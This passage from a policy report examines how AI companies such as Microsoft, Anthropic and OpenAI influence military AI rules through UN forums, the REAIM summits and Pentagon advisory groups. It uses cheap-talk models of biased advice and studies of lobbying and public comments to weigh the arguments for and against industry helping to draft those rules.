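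This limits how much difference removing the weapons red line can have made. Even if it had survived, lawmakers would have had no place for it in the Act. It might have influenced companies' own policies, or given engineers at a company like Airbus something to cite when they objected to a project, but these are guesses.

The European case is better evidence of influence than most of the American ones. Two members of the group gave matching accounts, one of them naming a lobbyist, and a leaked draft confirms that the text changed in the direction they described. There are no minutes, and the other side's account is missing. Whether this was regulatory capture depends on the use of AI in question. For face recognition and citizen scoring, industry probably weakened advice that lawmakers could have used, at least for a while. For weapons, the Parliament had already voted for a stronger position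 and the group endorsed it, so the companies mostly succeeded only in changing a word.

### The UN's roundtable with Microsoft

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva is an autonomous UN institute that depends on voluntary contributions. It launched the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024. According to *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2024), the UNIDIR programme behind the roundtable receives funding from Microsoft and the governments of Czechia, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. South Korea and Microsoft also support the roundtable itself.

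Microsoft, which also supplies AI to the Pentagon, helps pay for UNIDIR's roundtable, whereas in the American cases the Pentagon pays the companies that advise it. Besides the risk of information capture, there is a risk that an institute that relies on a vendor for funds may avoid subjects the vendor would dislike, or choose projects the vendor is likely to support. Having eight governments as donors reduces this risk, and nothing public suggests that Microsoft has vetoed a topic. UNIDIR describes the roundtable as neutral and independent, but its web page does not give the size of Microsoft's contribution, which would help outsiders judge that claim.

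The first meeting of UNIDIR's RAISE roundtable drew mainly on industry and researchers, with a few government representatives, according to UNIDIR's *Governance of artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024). UNIDIR's *RAISE* page now lists 26 members. Six work for companies: two for Microsoft, and one each for Hitachi America, Fujitsu, and the smaller AI companies Advai and Cassi AI. Others come from the Dutch foreign ministry, Kenya's defence ministry, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the UN human rights office. Two Chinese scholars and one from the Diplomatic Academy of Russia are also members, giving the roundtable a wider international membership than a Pentagon board could have.

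The list includes no frontier lab and no group that campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons. UNIDIR notes that some members chose not to be listed, so either could be present. This is an odd concession for a body that wants to build trust, because readers can't tell whether the unlisted members are diplomats or employees of a company that sells targeting software.

### What the roundtable has proposed

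The roundtable's main publication is the policy brief by Yasmin Afina and Giacomo Persi Paoli, both of UNIDIR, which came out in September 2024. It covers six priorities that participants chose at Bellagio: a shared knowledge base, trust, the human element, data practices, management of a system over its life cycle, and the risk of destabilization. Among the recommendations are:

- a regularly updated lexicon of how different states define terms such as "autonomy" and "control", and a similar list of risks, both of which UNIDIR would produce;
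- guidance on how international law applies to military AI, with each state setting out its own position;
- incentives for companies and armed forces to follow agreed principles;
- closer alignment of regulations between countries, and between the public and private sectors;
- red lines, provided that they rest on evidence and not on "exaggerated fears".

Some of this would clearly help a company like Microsoft, which sells in dozens of countries and saves money if those countries have the same rules. Afina and Persi Paoli mention lower costs as a benefit. Matching rules might also be good for everyone else, if the countries all adopted the stricter ones.

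The condition on red lines is more important. It is hard to meet for a weapon that nobody has used yet, although it sounds reasonable and would keep diplomats from banning things that exist only in fiction. Suppose a government proposed to prohibit any AI system from taking part in a decision to launch nuclear weapons. No such accident has happened, and the case for the prohibition is that the first one would be intolerable. The proposal would meet the condition if "evidence" includes tests and reasoning about how systems fail. But if the word means a record of harm, the prohibition could come only after the accident it was meant to prevent. In Brussels, industry members reportedly opposed the term "red lines", while this brief accepts it and postpones the argument.

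UNIDIR also runs an annual conference under the roundtable's name. At the 2025 event, David Sully, the chief executive of Advai, said that AI systems remain "very unrobust" and are easier to break than people think, according to Global Issues' *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'* (2025). Advai earns its money by testing AI, so the warning suited its business, but defence ministries also need to hear it before they buy AI systems. Michael Karimian of Microsoft told the same audience that clear safeguards were necessary and that companies had a responsibility to share what they learned.

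### From the roundtable to the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, on military AI and international security, on 24 December 2024. Two months earlier, UNIDIR had presented the roundtable to diplomats in New York at a side event of the Assembly's disarmament committee (UNIDIR, *The roundtable for AI, security and ethics*, 2024). The roundtable could therefore have influenced the resolution, and their content overlaps somewhat. The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain and implications for peace* (2024) affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, and the brief also discusses both the life cycle and the law.

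The overlap proves little, because the same language was already in use. The REAIM Blueprint for Action, issued at a summit in Seoul in September 2024, had called for responsible use of military AI throughout its "entire life cycle" and in line with international law. South Korea hosted that summit, supported the roundtable and sponsored the resolution with the Netherlands, another UNIDIR donor. The resolution would probably have contained these phrases even if Microsoft had never been involved. The brief's more distinctive ideas, such as the lexicon, are for UNIDIR or individual states to carry out, so their absence from a resolution would not mean that they had failed.

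The roundtable's clearer route into the UN is through General Assembly procedure. In a resolution, the General Assembly asked member states and other stakeholders for their views on military AI, and UNIDIR sent in a long submission with recommendations. UNIDIR's *AISE Markers Series* (2026) describes the 2025 conference, which companies attended, as a timely chance to exchange views while that request was open. A follow-up resolution, 80/58, provided for an informal exchange among states in Geneva in June 2026. UNIDIR scheduled its second conference for 18 and 19 June, straight after the exchange and in the same city, so company staff could meet delegates that week. Company staff could not vote, and no public record shows that any of them contributed wording to either resolution.

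### The military AI summits

The Seoul meeting was the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands held the first in The Hague in 2023, and Spain held the third in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Companies attend, speak and help to run sessions (Microsoft and UNIDIR hosted one together in Seoul), but only states endorse the final document, which is non-binding. The Dutch foreign ministry launched a Global Commission (GC REAIM) at the first summit. *Responsible by Design* (2025), the commission's report, offered guidance to states, armed forces and industry. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported that parts of it went into the 2026 summit's text.

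States were less willing to sign in 2026. That year's voluntary declaration had 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, risk assessments and robust testing. Of the 85 countries present, 35 had endorsed it by the close, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. More signed later, and the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) page of Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 45, compared with more than 60 that endorsed the Seoul document. Neither the United States nor China signed, and it is unclear whether there will be a fourth summit, according to an analysis by RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. Most of the leading AI companies are therefore based in countries that have not accepted the declaration, even though it is voluntary.

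While governments pulled back, companies took on a more defined role. At A Coruña, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a project to develop voluntary guidelines for companies that supply military AI, called the Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour. They first held a closed-door meeting with company representatives, including collaborators from Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation, according to UNIDIR (2026). Participants could repeat what they heard but not who had said it. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* page describes the framework as still in development and invites others to contribute.

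Here companies are helping to write standards for their own conduct, which they did only in part at Bellagio. UNIDIR says their participation is critical to making the framework useful, but that collaborating doesn't commit them to anything, so they can influence the standard without promising to meet it. The human rights office is a useful counterweight, but because the meeting is closed, outsiders won't know which requirements a company argued against.

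The framework is voluntary, but it could acquire some legal force through government contracts. UNIDIR hopes it will give governments more clarity when they buy military AI. If the Dutch defence ministry, for example, required every bidder for a drone contract to follow it, a standard that Microsoft and Hitachi had helped to draft would become a contract term for their competitors.

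## What research shows about advice from interested companies

Officials who ask a vendor for advice usually know that the vendor has an interest in the answer. Economists have worked out how much officials can still learn from such advice, using models simple enough to solve exactly. Other researchers have looked for corporate influence on AI policy in interviews, news reports and public comments. Their evidence is less clear-cut, and very little of it concerns the military.

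### How much a biased adviser reveals

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) set out the standard model of advice from an interested party. An adviser knows a fact that an official needs to make a decision affecting them both. The adviser can say anything, true or false, without penalty, and the official cannot check it. Economists call this "cheap talk".

Suppose a Pentagon official has to decide how much independence to allow a new drone, on a scale from 0 (an operator approves every step) to 1 (nobody intervenes after launch). The right level depends on how well the software works, which only the manufacturer knows. Before hearing any advice, the official thinks every level between 0 and 1 is equally likely to be right. The official wants the right level, but the manufacturer wants one that is higher by an amount b, which the official knows, because more independent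 drones sell better. For each of them, the harm from missing the level they want grows with the square of the distance, so missing by 0.2 is four times as bad as missing by 0.1.

Without advice, the official's best choice is 0.5, and the expected squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Now let b be 0.1. If the official believed every exact figure, a company that knew the right level was 0.5 would report 0.6. If the official learned to subtract 0.1, the company would add 0.2, and so on until the figures were useless. But the company can credibly say whether the right level is "low" (0 to 0.3) or "high" (0.3 to 1). The official then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high".

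The company has no reason to lie about this. If the right level is 0.25, it wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it says "low". If the right level is 0.35, it wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it says "high". If the right level is exactly 0.3, it wants 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so either answer suits it equally. The line between "low" and "high" therefore falls at 0.3 rather than in the middle of the scale.

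A range of length L adds L³/12 to the expected squared error. Ranges of 0.3 and 0.7 together add (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, so vague advice from a biased company removes more than 60 percent of the error expected without advice.

A company with this bias cannot credibly say anything more precise. Dean's lecture notes, *Cheap Talk* (2017), derive the rule for an adviser who wants a lower outcome than the official does. Reversed for the drone company, which wants a higher outcome, the rule is that each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b. N ranges therefore fit on the scale only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. For three ranges and a bias of 0.1, that figure is 1.2, so three ranges do not fit.

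| Company's bias (b) | Most ranges it can credibly distinguish | Dividing lines | Official's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.083 |

At 0.25 and above, the official learns nothing. These results are also best cases because, as Dean points out, there is always another equilibrium in which the official ignores the adviser, and the adviser therefore has no reason to say anything meaningful.

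The official in this model knows the company's bias and corrects for it, so the final choices are too high as often and by as much as they are too low. The bias still makes those choices less precise, which also hurts the company. Its expected loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.01 if the official could learn the exact truth. A company with an honest case therefore has a selfish reason to want independent tests, because they would let it prove claims that aren't credible on its word alone.

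An admission against interest is also more informative than a boast. When the adviser says "low", the official's expected squared error is 0.0075. When the adviser says "high", it is 0.041, more than five times as large. Anthropic's statement that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare was such an admission, if one assumes that the company mainly wanted to sell more. An official who thought that Anthropic wanted strict limits for other reasons would discount the same statement, so officials need to know which way an adviser is biased.

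Officials may not know about an adviser's financial interests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that some agencies were wrongly appointing most or all of a committee's members as "representatives" of outside groups, according to its testimony *Federal Advisory Committee Act*. Representatives skip the conflict-of-interest review. That does little harm when the member is an executive openly speaking for a cloud provider, since everyone can guess the direction of the bias, but more when the member is a professor whom the agency chose for independent judgment and who owns shares in a drone company.

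The cheap-talk model also assumes that the official can't check anything, which is often untrue. The Pentagon tested each Claude model itself before approving it. Where officials can run such tests, or can punish a false statement, as the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance bill would allow, a biased company can convey much more than the cheap-talk model predicts. That model fits best where only the company has the facts, such as how an unreleased AI model behaved in training.

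### Adding a second adviser

An official who gets vague advice from one biased adviser might consult a second. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, studied an official who consults two experts in turn. Both experts know the relevant fact, and the second hears what the first has said. The official gains nothing from the second expert if both want to push the decision in the same direction, but consulting both always helps if they want to push it in opposite directions.

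A simplified version of the drone case shows how, using an illustrative rule rather than the one in Krishna and Morgan's proofs. The drone maker still wants 0.1 more independence than is right. A second company, which sells control stations for human operators, wants 0.1 less than is right. Both expect the official to accept the drone maker's figure unless the second company objects, and to choose a figure 0.2 lower if it does.

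Suppose the right level is 0.5. If the drone maker reports 0.5, the second company can accept it and get 0.5, or object and get 0.3. Both are equally far from the 0.4 it wants, so it has no reason to object. If the drone maker reports 0.6 instead, the second company objects and the official chooses 0.4. That is worse for the drone maker than the 0.5 it would have got by telling the truth, so it no longer gains from small exaggerations.

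A large one still does. If the drone maker reports 0.8, the second company objects, and the official goes down to 0.6, which is exactly what the drone maker wanted. Krishna and Morgan proved that a single round of advice cannot bring out the whole truth in every case. A longer debate, in which the first expert can answer the second, sometimes can.

The model provides a reason other than fairness for the Federal Advisory Committee Act's rule on balanced membership. In the model, a group's advice is more informative when its members' interests conflict on the question being decided. A working group of eight vendors that all want fewer limits on use would be no more informative about those limits than the least biased of them alone. The same eight might be very informative about whether government tests should cover open models, since developers of open and closed models want different answers.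 If the Pentagon had left only Anthropic out of its planned group, it could have lost the most useful check on the other members' advice about surveillance, whatever officials thought of Anthropic's motives.

A single opponent can be enough to counter a company's advice, so headcounts matter less than one might expect, but the opponent has to be informed. In Krishna and Morgan's model, both experts know the fact equally well. A civil liberties group that has a seat on a board but can't see an AI model's test results can object to a company's figure without knowing whether it is wrong. The official already expected the group to object, so the objection doesn't help the official judge whether the figure is right.

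The model also describes advice to one person who decides alone, so it fits a Pentagon official better than it fits the European expert group of 2018, where industry's power to withhold consent mattered at least as much as its knowledge.

### How companies reach policymakers

Models of this kind don't show which channels companies use in practice. Wei and colleagues asked people who had seen companies use them. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each with congressional staff, academics and members of advocacy groups and think tanks, mostly in the United States. They showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence and asked which were most relevant to AI policy.

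| Channel | Interviews naming it (of 17) | An example interviewees gave |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Workshops that frame which harms from AI matter |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to technology executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
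| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's pledge to fund candidates |
| Information overload | 1 | A flood of comments on a federal risk framework |

The table suggests that companies gain more by deciding what officials discuss than by overwhelming them with documents. One AI ethics researcher said that attention to text and image generators causes other uses of AI, including military ones, to be ignored. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military, which knows its own statistics far better than any critic.

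Another interviewee, an expert at a technical research organization, called "industry consensus" by far the biggest channel of influence. This fits poorly with Krishna and Morgan's model, in which a second company with the same bias adds nothing. A sensible official in that model would not give a view extra weight just because ten vendors share it. If real officials treat the agreement as evidence, a forum of vendors could mislead them more than a single vendor would.

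The numbers are counts of mentions, and a channel that 15 people mention may still not have changed any rule. Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and they contacted nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the companies' side is missing. Showing interviewees a list of channels may also have prompted some answers. Most interviewees were worried but did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They mainly feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed the older worry that companies would use rules to keep competitors out.

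Counts of lobbyists and witnesses measure access more directly. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent from 2022 to 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them, according to figures from the advocacy group Public Citizen that Wei and colleagues cite. In the European Union, 77 percent of senior Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 witnesses came from the technology industry, and some participants portrayed stricter regulation as infeasible or even anti-American. Testimony is a good record of the arguments senators heard, but it can't show whether those arguments changed their views.

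In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms that can enable capture, from lobbying and private meetings to "hyping technologies", and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Arguments justifying a company's position appeared in 49 articles. The most common were claims that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and complaints about red tape (15).

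These figures depend heavily on the choice of articles. Researchers had shared 25 of them in a private forum, having picked them because they dealt with regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from a systematic search around international AI summits and the negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second. Moves between government and industry jobs appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent. The Reuters figures are a better guide to ordinary coverage, but they don't measure how often companies lobby, since most lobbying never makes the news.

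The labels also involved a lot of judgment. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then agreed on final labels through discussion, which is a legitimate method, but a different team might have reached a different total.

Birhane and colleagues want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but they also write that their study does not measure how much capture occurs, which limits the support it can give to their call for urgency. Many of the study's 249 instances are tactics with no known effect on policy, so they would not count as capture under Wei and colleagues' definition. An investigator looking at a Pentagon forum could use the study as a checklist, since it has separate entries for private meetings, officials' shareholdings and a company's direct role in drafting.

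### Public comments and the rules that follow

Public comments are the best-documented form of company advice, because US agencies post most of them online. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examined what evidence commenters gave federal agencies about AI. The study covered 40 dockets (files on a proposed rule or a request for information) from ten agencies. The researchers obtained 13,698 comments and analysed 2,664, leaving out mainly those shorter than two pages. They used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared a sample of its results with those of human readers.

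Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organization. In comments of equal length, for each source that a business cited:

- universities cited 2.4;
- civil society organizations cited 2.3;
- government bodies cited 2.2;
- trade associations and coalitions cited 1.7;
- individuals cited 0.6.

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, the widest gap for any type of source. Trade associations cited far more laws and government documents than individual firms did, so perhaps companies leave the legal argument to their associations.

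About half of business comments cited the company's own work, but this was not unusual among commenters. Thirty-eight commenters from civil society, business, universities and trade associations made 55 percent of all the self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39 percent for universities. Tran and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory, and the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

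They find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. That is right about information overload, but less convincing about officials' dependence on a company for facts, which matters more for frontier AI. An official can look up a cited article, but if a lab writes that its internal tests found no dangerous behaviour and cites nothing, the official has to take its word or ignore the claim. Comments with few sources are harder to check, so officials can depend heavily on a company even when its comments cite very little.

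Tran and colleagues could not test whether any of this evidence changed a rule, because many of the dockets have not led to one. Researchers studying other fields have tried, and their results conflict. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined whether federal agencies favour business commenters. According to Tran and colleagues, that paper and two related ones show that agencies respond to both the number and content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Two earlier studies, from 1998 and 2002, found little evidence that businesses had an advantage.

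A more recent study by Alexander Love covers 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a public comment, they made no accompanying change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. They often cited comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them, apparently to protect the rule against a lawsuit. Counting how often an agency mentions a company would therefore overestimate the company's influence.

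Even a well-established link between what businesses ask for and what agencies do would not show why the link exists. Businesses might get more changes because they have more power, or because they know which requirements won't work. In a survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency, also cited by Tran and colleagues, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Companies can often supply those more easily than the public can. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter makes the general point that a rule can match one group's wishes without that group having captured it.

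All the research on whether comments change rules depends on comparing the proposed rule, the comments and the final rule. For a Pentagon directive, outsiders usually have only the final version. The AI ethics principles of 2020 are an exception, but a single case isn't enough to establish a pattern.

### Whether a seat on a committee pays

It seems plausible that a seat on an advisory committee helps a company win contracts or friendlier rules, but one literature search in December 2026 found no study that measured either effect. A single search could easily have missed one.

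Some of the work is descriptive. An undated investigation by the Center for Public Integrity counted at least 900 federal advisory bodies with some 67,000 members, and reported that industry representatives packed some of them so heavily that other views went unheard. In *Contractual Politics and the Institutionalization of Bureaucratic Influence*, Parker and Parker use data collected under the Federal Advisory Committee Act to study how interest groups gain influence. According to a review on their publisher's website, they argue that "implicit political contracts", or unwritten bargains, are a cost-effective way for groups and parties to organize that influence. A narrower question is whether a company earns more because one of its executives has a seat.

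Comparing companies that have seats with companies that don't is not enough to show what effect a seat has. Agencies tend to appoint people from large, capable firms, which win more contracts anyway. The four cloud providers with employees on the National Security Commission on AI, for example, might well have won contracts without those seats. A better study would follow similar companies over time, such as several mid-sized drone makers that an agency considered for the same vacancy, and check whether the one it picked did better than the others afterwards. It would also have to measure effects on contracts and rules separately, because a company with a seat might learn what the Pentagon plans to buy and win contracts that way without changing any policy.

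Researchers could attempt this for committees under the Act, because the government keeps a database of their appointments, but not for a forum that publishes no member list, such as the working group OpenAI announced in March 2026.

### Classified military forums

Secrecy limits nearly all the evidence above. Journalists can report a private meeting only if somebody tells them about it. Wei and colleagues list two current or former congressional staffers among their interviewees, but nobody they describe as a Pentagon or intelligence official. No public study measures what companies say in classified meetings on military AI, or what officials do as a result.

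Companies' influence may be stronger when meetings are secret. Few of their natural opponents have security clearances, so the informed second adviser in Krishna and Morgan's model is likely to be missing. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If so, their published positions are a poor guide to what they say in closed meetings.

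AI companies probably have less influence on military rules than on civilian regulation. The Pentagon is a powerful customer that can test a model, turn to a competitor or refuse, as it did with Anthropic. In Crawford and Sobel's model, only the adviser knows the relevant fact, but in a meeting about drone software, the company knows how its software behaves and the officers know what combat does to equipment and people. Each side could mislead the other. A lab might overstate how well its model recognizes vehicles, and an officer might understate how often the drone will lose its radio link.

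Someone with a clearance could learn more by comparing what a company told officials about its model with how the model later performed in the Pentagon's own tests. If the company's claims were consistently too optimistic, that would be evidence of bias. If a rule relied on those claims even after the tests had contradicted them, that would be much stronger evidence of capture than any count of meetings.

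## Arguments for and against companies helping to write the rules

Few people in this debate want officials to write rules on military AI without talking to the companies that make it. Even Wei and colleagues, whose subject is regulatory capture, call some industry participation "both inevitable and desirable". The dispute is over whether a company should only answer questions or also help choose the subject, mark up the draft or be able to veto the result.

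### What companies know

The usual argument for participation is that companies know things nobody else does, and that officials who have never done safety work on AI models will struggle to write sensible rules about it. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, published by RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, starts from the view that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of advanced AI in time. A few private firms do most of the frontier research, and the technology changes faster than regulators can respond. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists seven safety tasks for which only a model's developer could take primary responsibility, such as checking training data for security flaws and monitoring how customers use the model.

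Ball notes that developers adjust their models almost every week. Suppose the Pentagon, which is used to testing missiles, requires a full field test whenever a drone's software changes. The testers would never finish one test before the next update arrived, so units would either fly old software or ignore the rule. A company engineer would spot the problem at once and might suggest testing only the updates that affect how the drone recognizes targets. That rule would be better, but unless somebody checked, the company would decide which updates need testing.

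Ball's own example of a rule that aged badly is regulating only models above a certain size, which legislators usually measure by the computing power used in training. Many such thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability in a later stage of training. Consulting AI companies may not prevent this kind of mistake. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold, even though companies had plenty of access to EU officials during the negotiations.

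Companies also know less about combat than about their own software. Toh and Ayoub report that autonomous drones sent to Ukraine by US start-ups often made errors, were hard to repair and failed against fairly basic electronic jamming. A Ukrainian drone operator would have been a better adviser on jamming than the manufacturer.

Companies' knowledge is a reason for them to give evidence, but not to draft the rule. A witness at a trial may know more than anyone else in court but doesn't write the verdict. In practice, giving evidence and drafting are harder to separate, because useful evidence often comes as a proposed edit, as with the labs' request to the White House about A/B tests.

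### The shortage of government experts

Officials could rely less on companies if they had more experts of their own. As of February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), which describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI that month, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The armed services and other parts of the Pentagon are also supposed to have their own staff for this oversight.

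The Pentagon also has a council where its different parts are meant to solve such problems together. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarizes the audit. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told the auditors that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with.

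The shortage goes beyond one office. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon's civilian workforce shrank by 82,940 people, or 10.7 percent, between December 2024 and January 2026. In a separate study of how agencies buy AI, GAO interviewed officials at five agencies, including the Pentagon, and listed access to subject matter experts among the main difficulties they described.

Supporters of participation can fairly argue that the government has to regulate with the staff it has, and that a rule written with vendors' advice is better than one written with no expert advice. But the Pentagon created part of this shortage itself. Even at $250,000 each in pay and benefits, seven more specialists would cost $1.75 million a year, less than one percent of the ceiling on a single lab's 2025 contract. Labs pay such people much more, so some posts would be hard to fill at any salary the government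 can offer. Still, a department that relies on vendors because its own posts are empty has less reason to fill them, and will be less able to check what vendors tell it in future.

More staff would not settle whether the office's priority is to scrutinize AI systems or to promote their use. GAO notes that the office's responsible AI division was supposed both to assess systems rigorously and to remove policy barriers to using them. Since August 2025, the whole AI office has reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael, who negotiated the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI. Wei and colleagues warn that an agency with two missions may achieve only one of them.

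### Companies as a check on the state

Anthropic's supporters argue that a company can stop a government from doing something harmful that the law does not yet address. As of April 2026, Congress had set no limits on the Pentagon's use of AI models, and analysts and soldiers have to follow lawful orders. A vendor is one of the few parties that can foresee a new kind of surveillance and decline to supply it. The best evidence for this view is OpenAI's March 2026 amendment, which expressly restricted tracking Americans through purchased data.

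This check is fairly weak. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI on its own terms, because eight other companies signed. A company also interprets its own red lines. In January 2026 two Pentagon units opened a $100 million contest for technology that turns a commander's orders into missions for drone swarms. Toh and Ayoub report that one successful team plans to use an OpenAI model to translate spoken commands into instructions for the drones. A month later OpenAI announced a red line against directing autonomous weapons. OpenAI could say that the commander directs the swarm and the model only translates. A critic could answer that a bad translation might send the swarm to the wrong street. OpenAI's reading prevails unless the Pentagon objects.

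A company can also act as a check without a seat in a forum, as Anthropic did by refusing to sign. In a working group, a lab could raise its objection earlier and might persuade other labs to join it. But it could trade the objection for something it wanted more, such as faster procurement, and if nobody kept minutes, no outsider would find out.

### Who should decide how a military acts

Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and some of the AI industry's strongest critics agree that unelected executives should not decide the rules for military AI. Hegseth used this argument to demand that Anthropic drop its limits on military use, while the critics use it to call for stricter limits from the government.

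David Karpf, who has analyzed technology executives' manifestos for years, wants the public to stop entrusting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with so much power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the industry should not be allowed to police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not devise it. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, took a similar position in Semafor's *Debatable*, a written debate about executives' influence on AI law. All three were discussing AI regulation in general, but their reasoning applies at least as well to weapons.

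If a lab refused to let its model choose targets in a city, Hegseth would leave the decision to a commander acting within the law, while Karpf's reasoning implies that legislators should make it. Both would take the decision away from the lab. If Congress then passed nothing, the commander would decide, and the critics would have helped Hegseth get the result he wanted. They can avoid this only by getting a law passed. In October 2026, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for Congress to do this by putting safeguards in the fiscal 2027 defence authorization act.

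Hegseth has a better claim to decide the rules than Amodei. Neither man was elected, but an elected President chose Hegseth and the Senate confirmed him. This claim is weaker when a rule is secret, because voters can't hold anyone responsible for a text they have never seen. It also counts only against giving companies a veto, not against letting them advise. An official who listens to a vendor can still say no, if they understand the subject well enough to know when they should.

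### Profit, agendas and smaller rivals

A company can profit from loose rules, or from rules its competitors can't afford to follow. Toh and Ayoub report that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has blamed the West's loss of deterrence against China on excessive regulation and bureaucracy. He may be right, but Palantir would also sell more software under lighter rules.

The R Street Institute argues that AI safety rules defended on ethical grounds can favour established firms as much as if those firms had lobbied for them directly. It draws on an economists' story about "Bootleggers and Baptists", in which Baptists supported laws that closed bars on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported the same laws because they removed the legal competition.

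If officials treat strict advice as a sign that a company wants to exclude rivals, and lax advice as a sign that it wants to sell more, then no advice can ever count in its favour. They have to judge the proposal itself. In 2019, for example, the Defense Innovation Board decided not to require a complete off switch for every AI system. The decision suited manufacturers, but the board gave a military reason for it, and officials can't tell whether that reason is good just by knowing who benefits.

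The objection about agenda-setting is harder to answer. A company that joins before there is a draft can influence which questions the draft addresses, and everyone who joins later reacts to what is already written. In the European expert group of 2018, the red line on autonomous weapons had been removed before the public saw an official draft. Industry doesn't always write the first version, however. The Pentagon came up with "any lawful use" itself. Where companies do join early, Wei and colleagues recommend letting other groups in at the same stage.

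Large vendors can also shut out smaller ones, as some companies not invited to the White House briefing of August 2026 feared. Ball adds that a rule based on model size becomes harder on small firms over time. He expects an ability that is expensive today to cost roughly a tenth as much in a year, so a threshold aimed at the largest models would soon apply to modest ones too. He would regulate the leading companies instead of particular models.

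Yet Ball also gives a good reason for joint meetings. Labs risk breaking antitrust law if they exchange safety information directly, so they need the government or another third party as a go-between. The same meetings would also make it easy for those present to agree on terms that suit them all. Having an official chair the meetings, with a written agenda and minutes, would make such agreements harder without stopping the exchange of safety information.

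Secrecy makes all of these problems worse because outsiders cannot correct mistakes. Public criticism led OpenAI to tighten its surveillance limit, but outsiders had no text of the White House framework to criticize. Defenders of secrecy have a point about test results, which could show an enemy how to defeat a weapon. Their case is much weaker for rules on who must approve a weapon, which the Pentagon publishes in Directive 3000.09.

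### When the customer silences its advisers

Most of these objections are based on the assumption that officials give way to pressure from companies. The Pentagon can also put pressure on companies, because a vendor that gives unwelcome advice may lose its contract. Every lab saw what happened to Anthropic, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to drop companies that show a pattern of conduct at odds with its policies.

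Suppose an official tells a working group of five labs that the Pentagon plans to drop a test of how drones behave when they lose their radio link. All five think the test is useful. If objecting carries even a 5 percent chance of losing a $200 million contract, its expected cost to a lab is $10 million. Keeping the test would mainly benefit soldiers and civilians, and the other four labs would share any credit. Each lab therefore waits for another to object, none does, and the official records that industry agreed. Anyone reading the minutes later might conclude that the companies had got rid of the test.

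Unlike advisers in the standard models of biased advice, advisers here have something to lose by speaking, so a forum can produce a false consensus even when its members don't want to mislead anyone.

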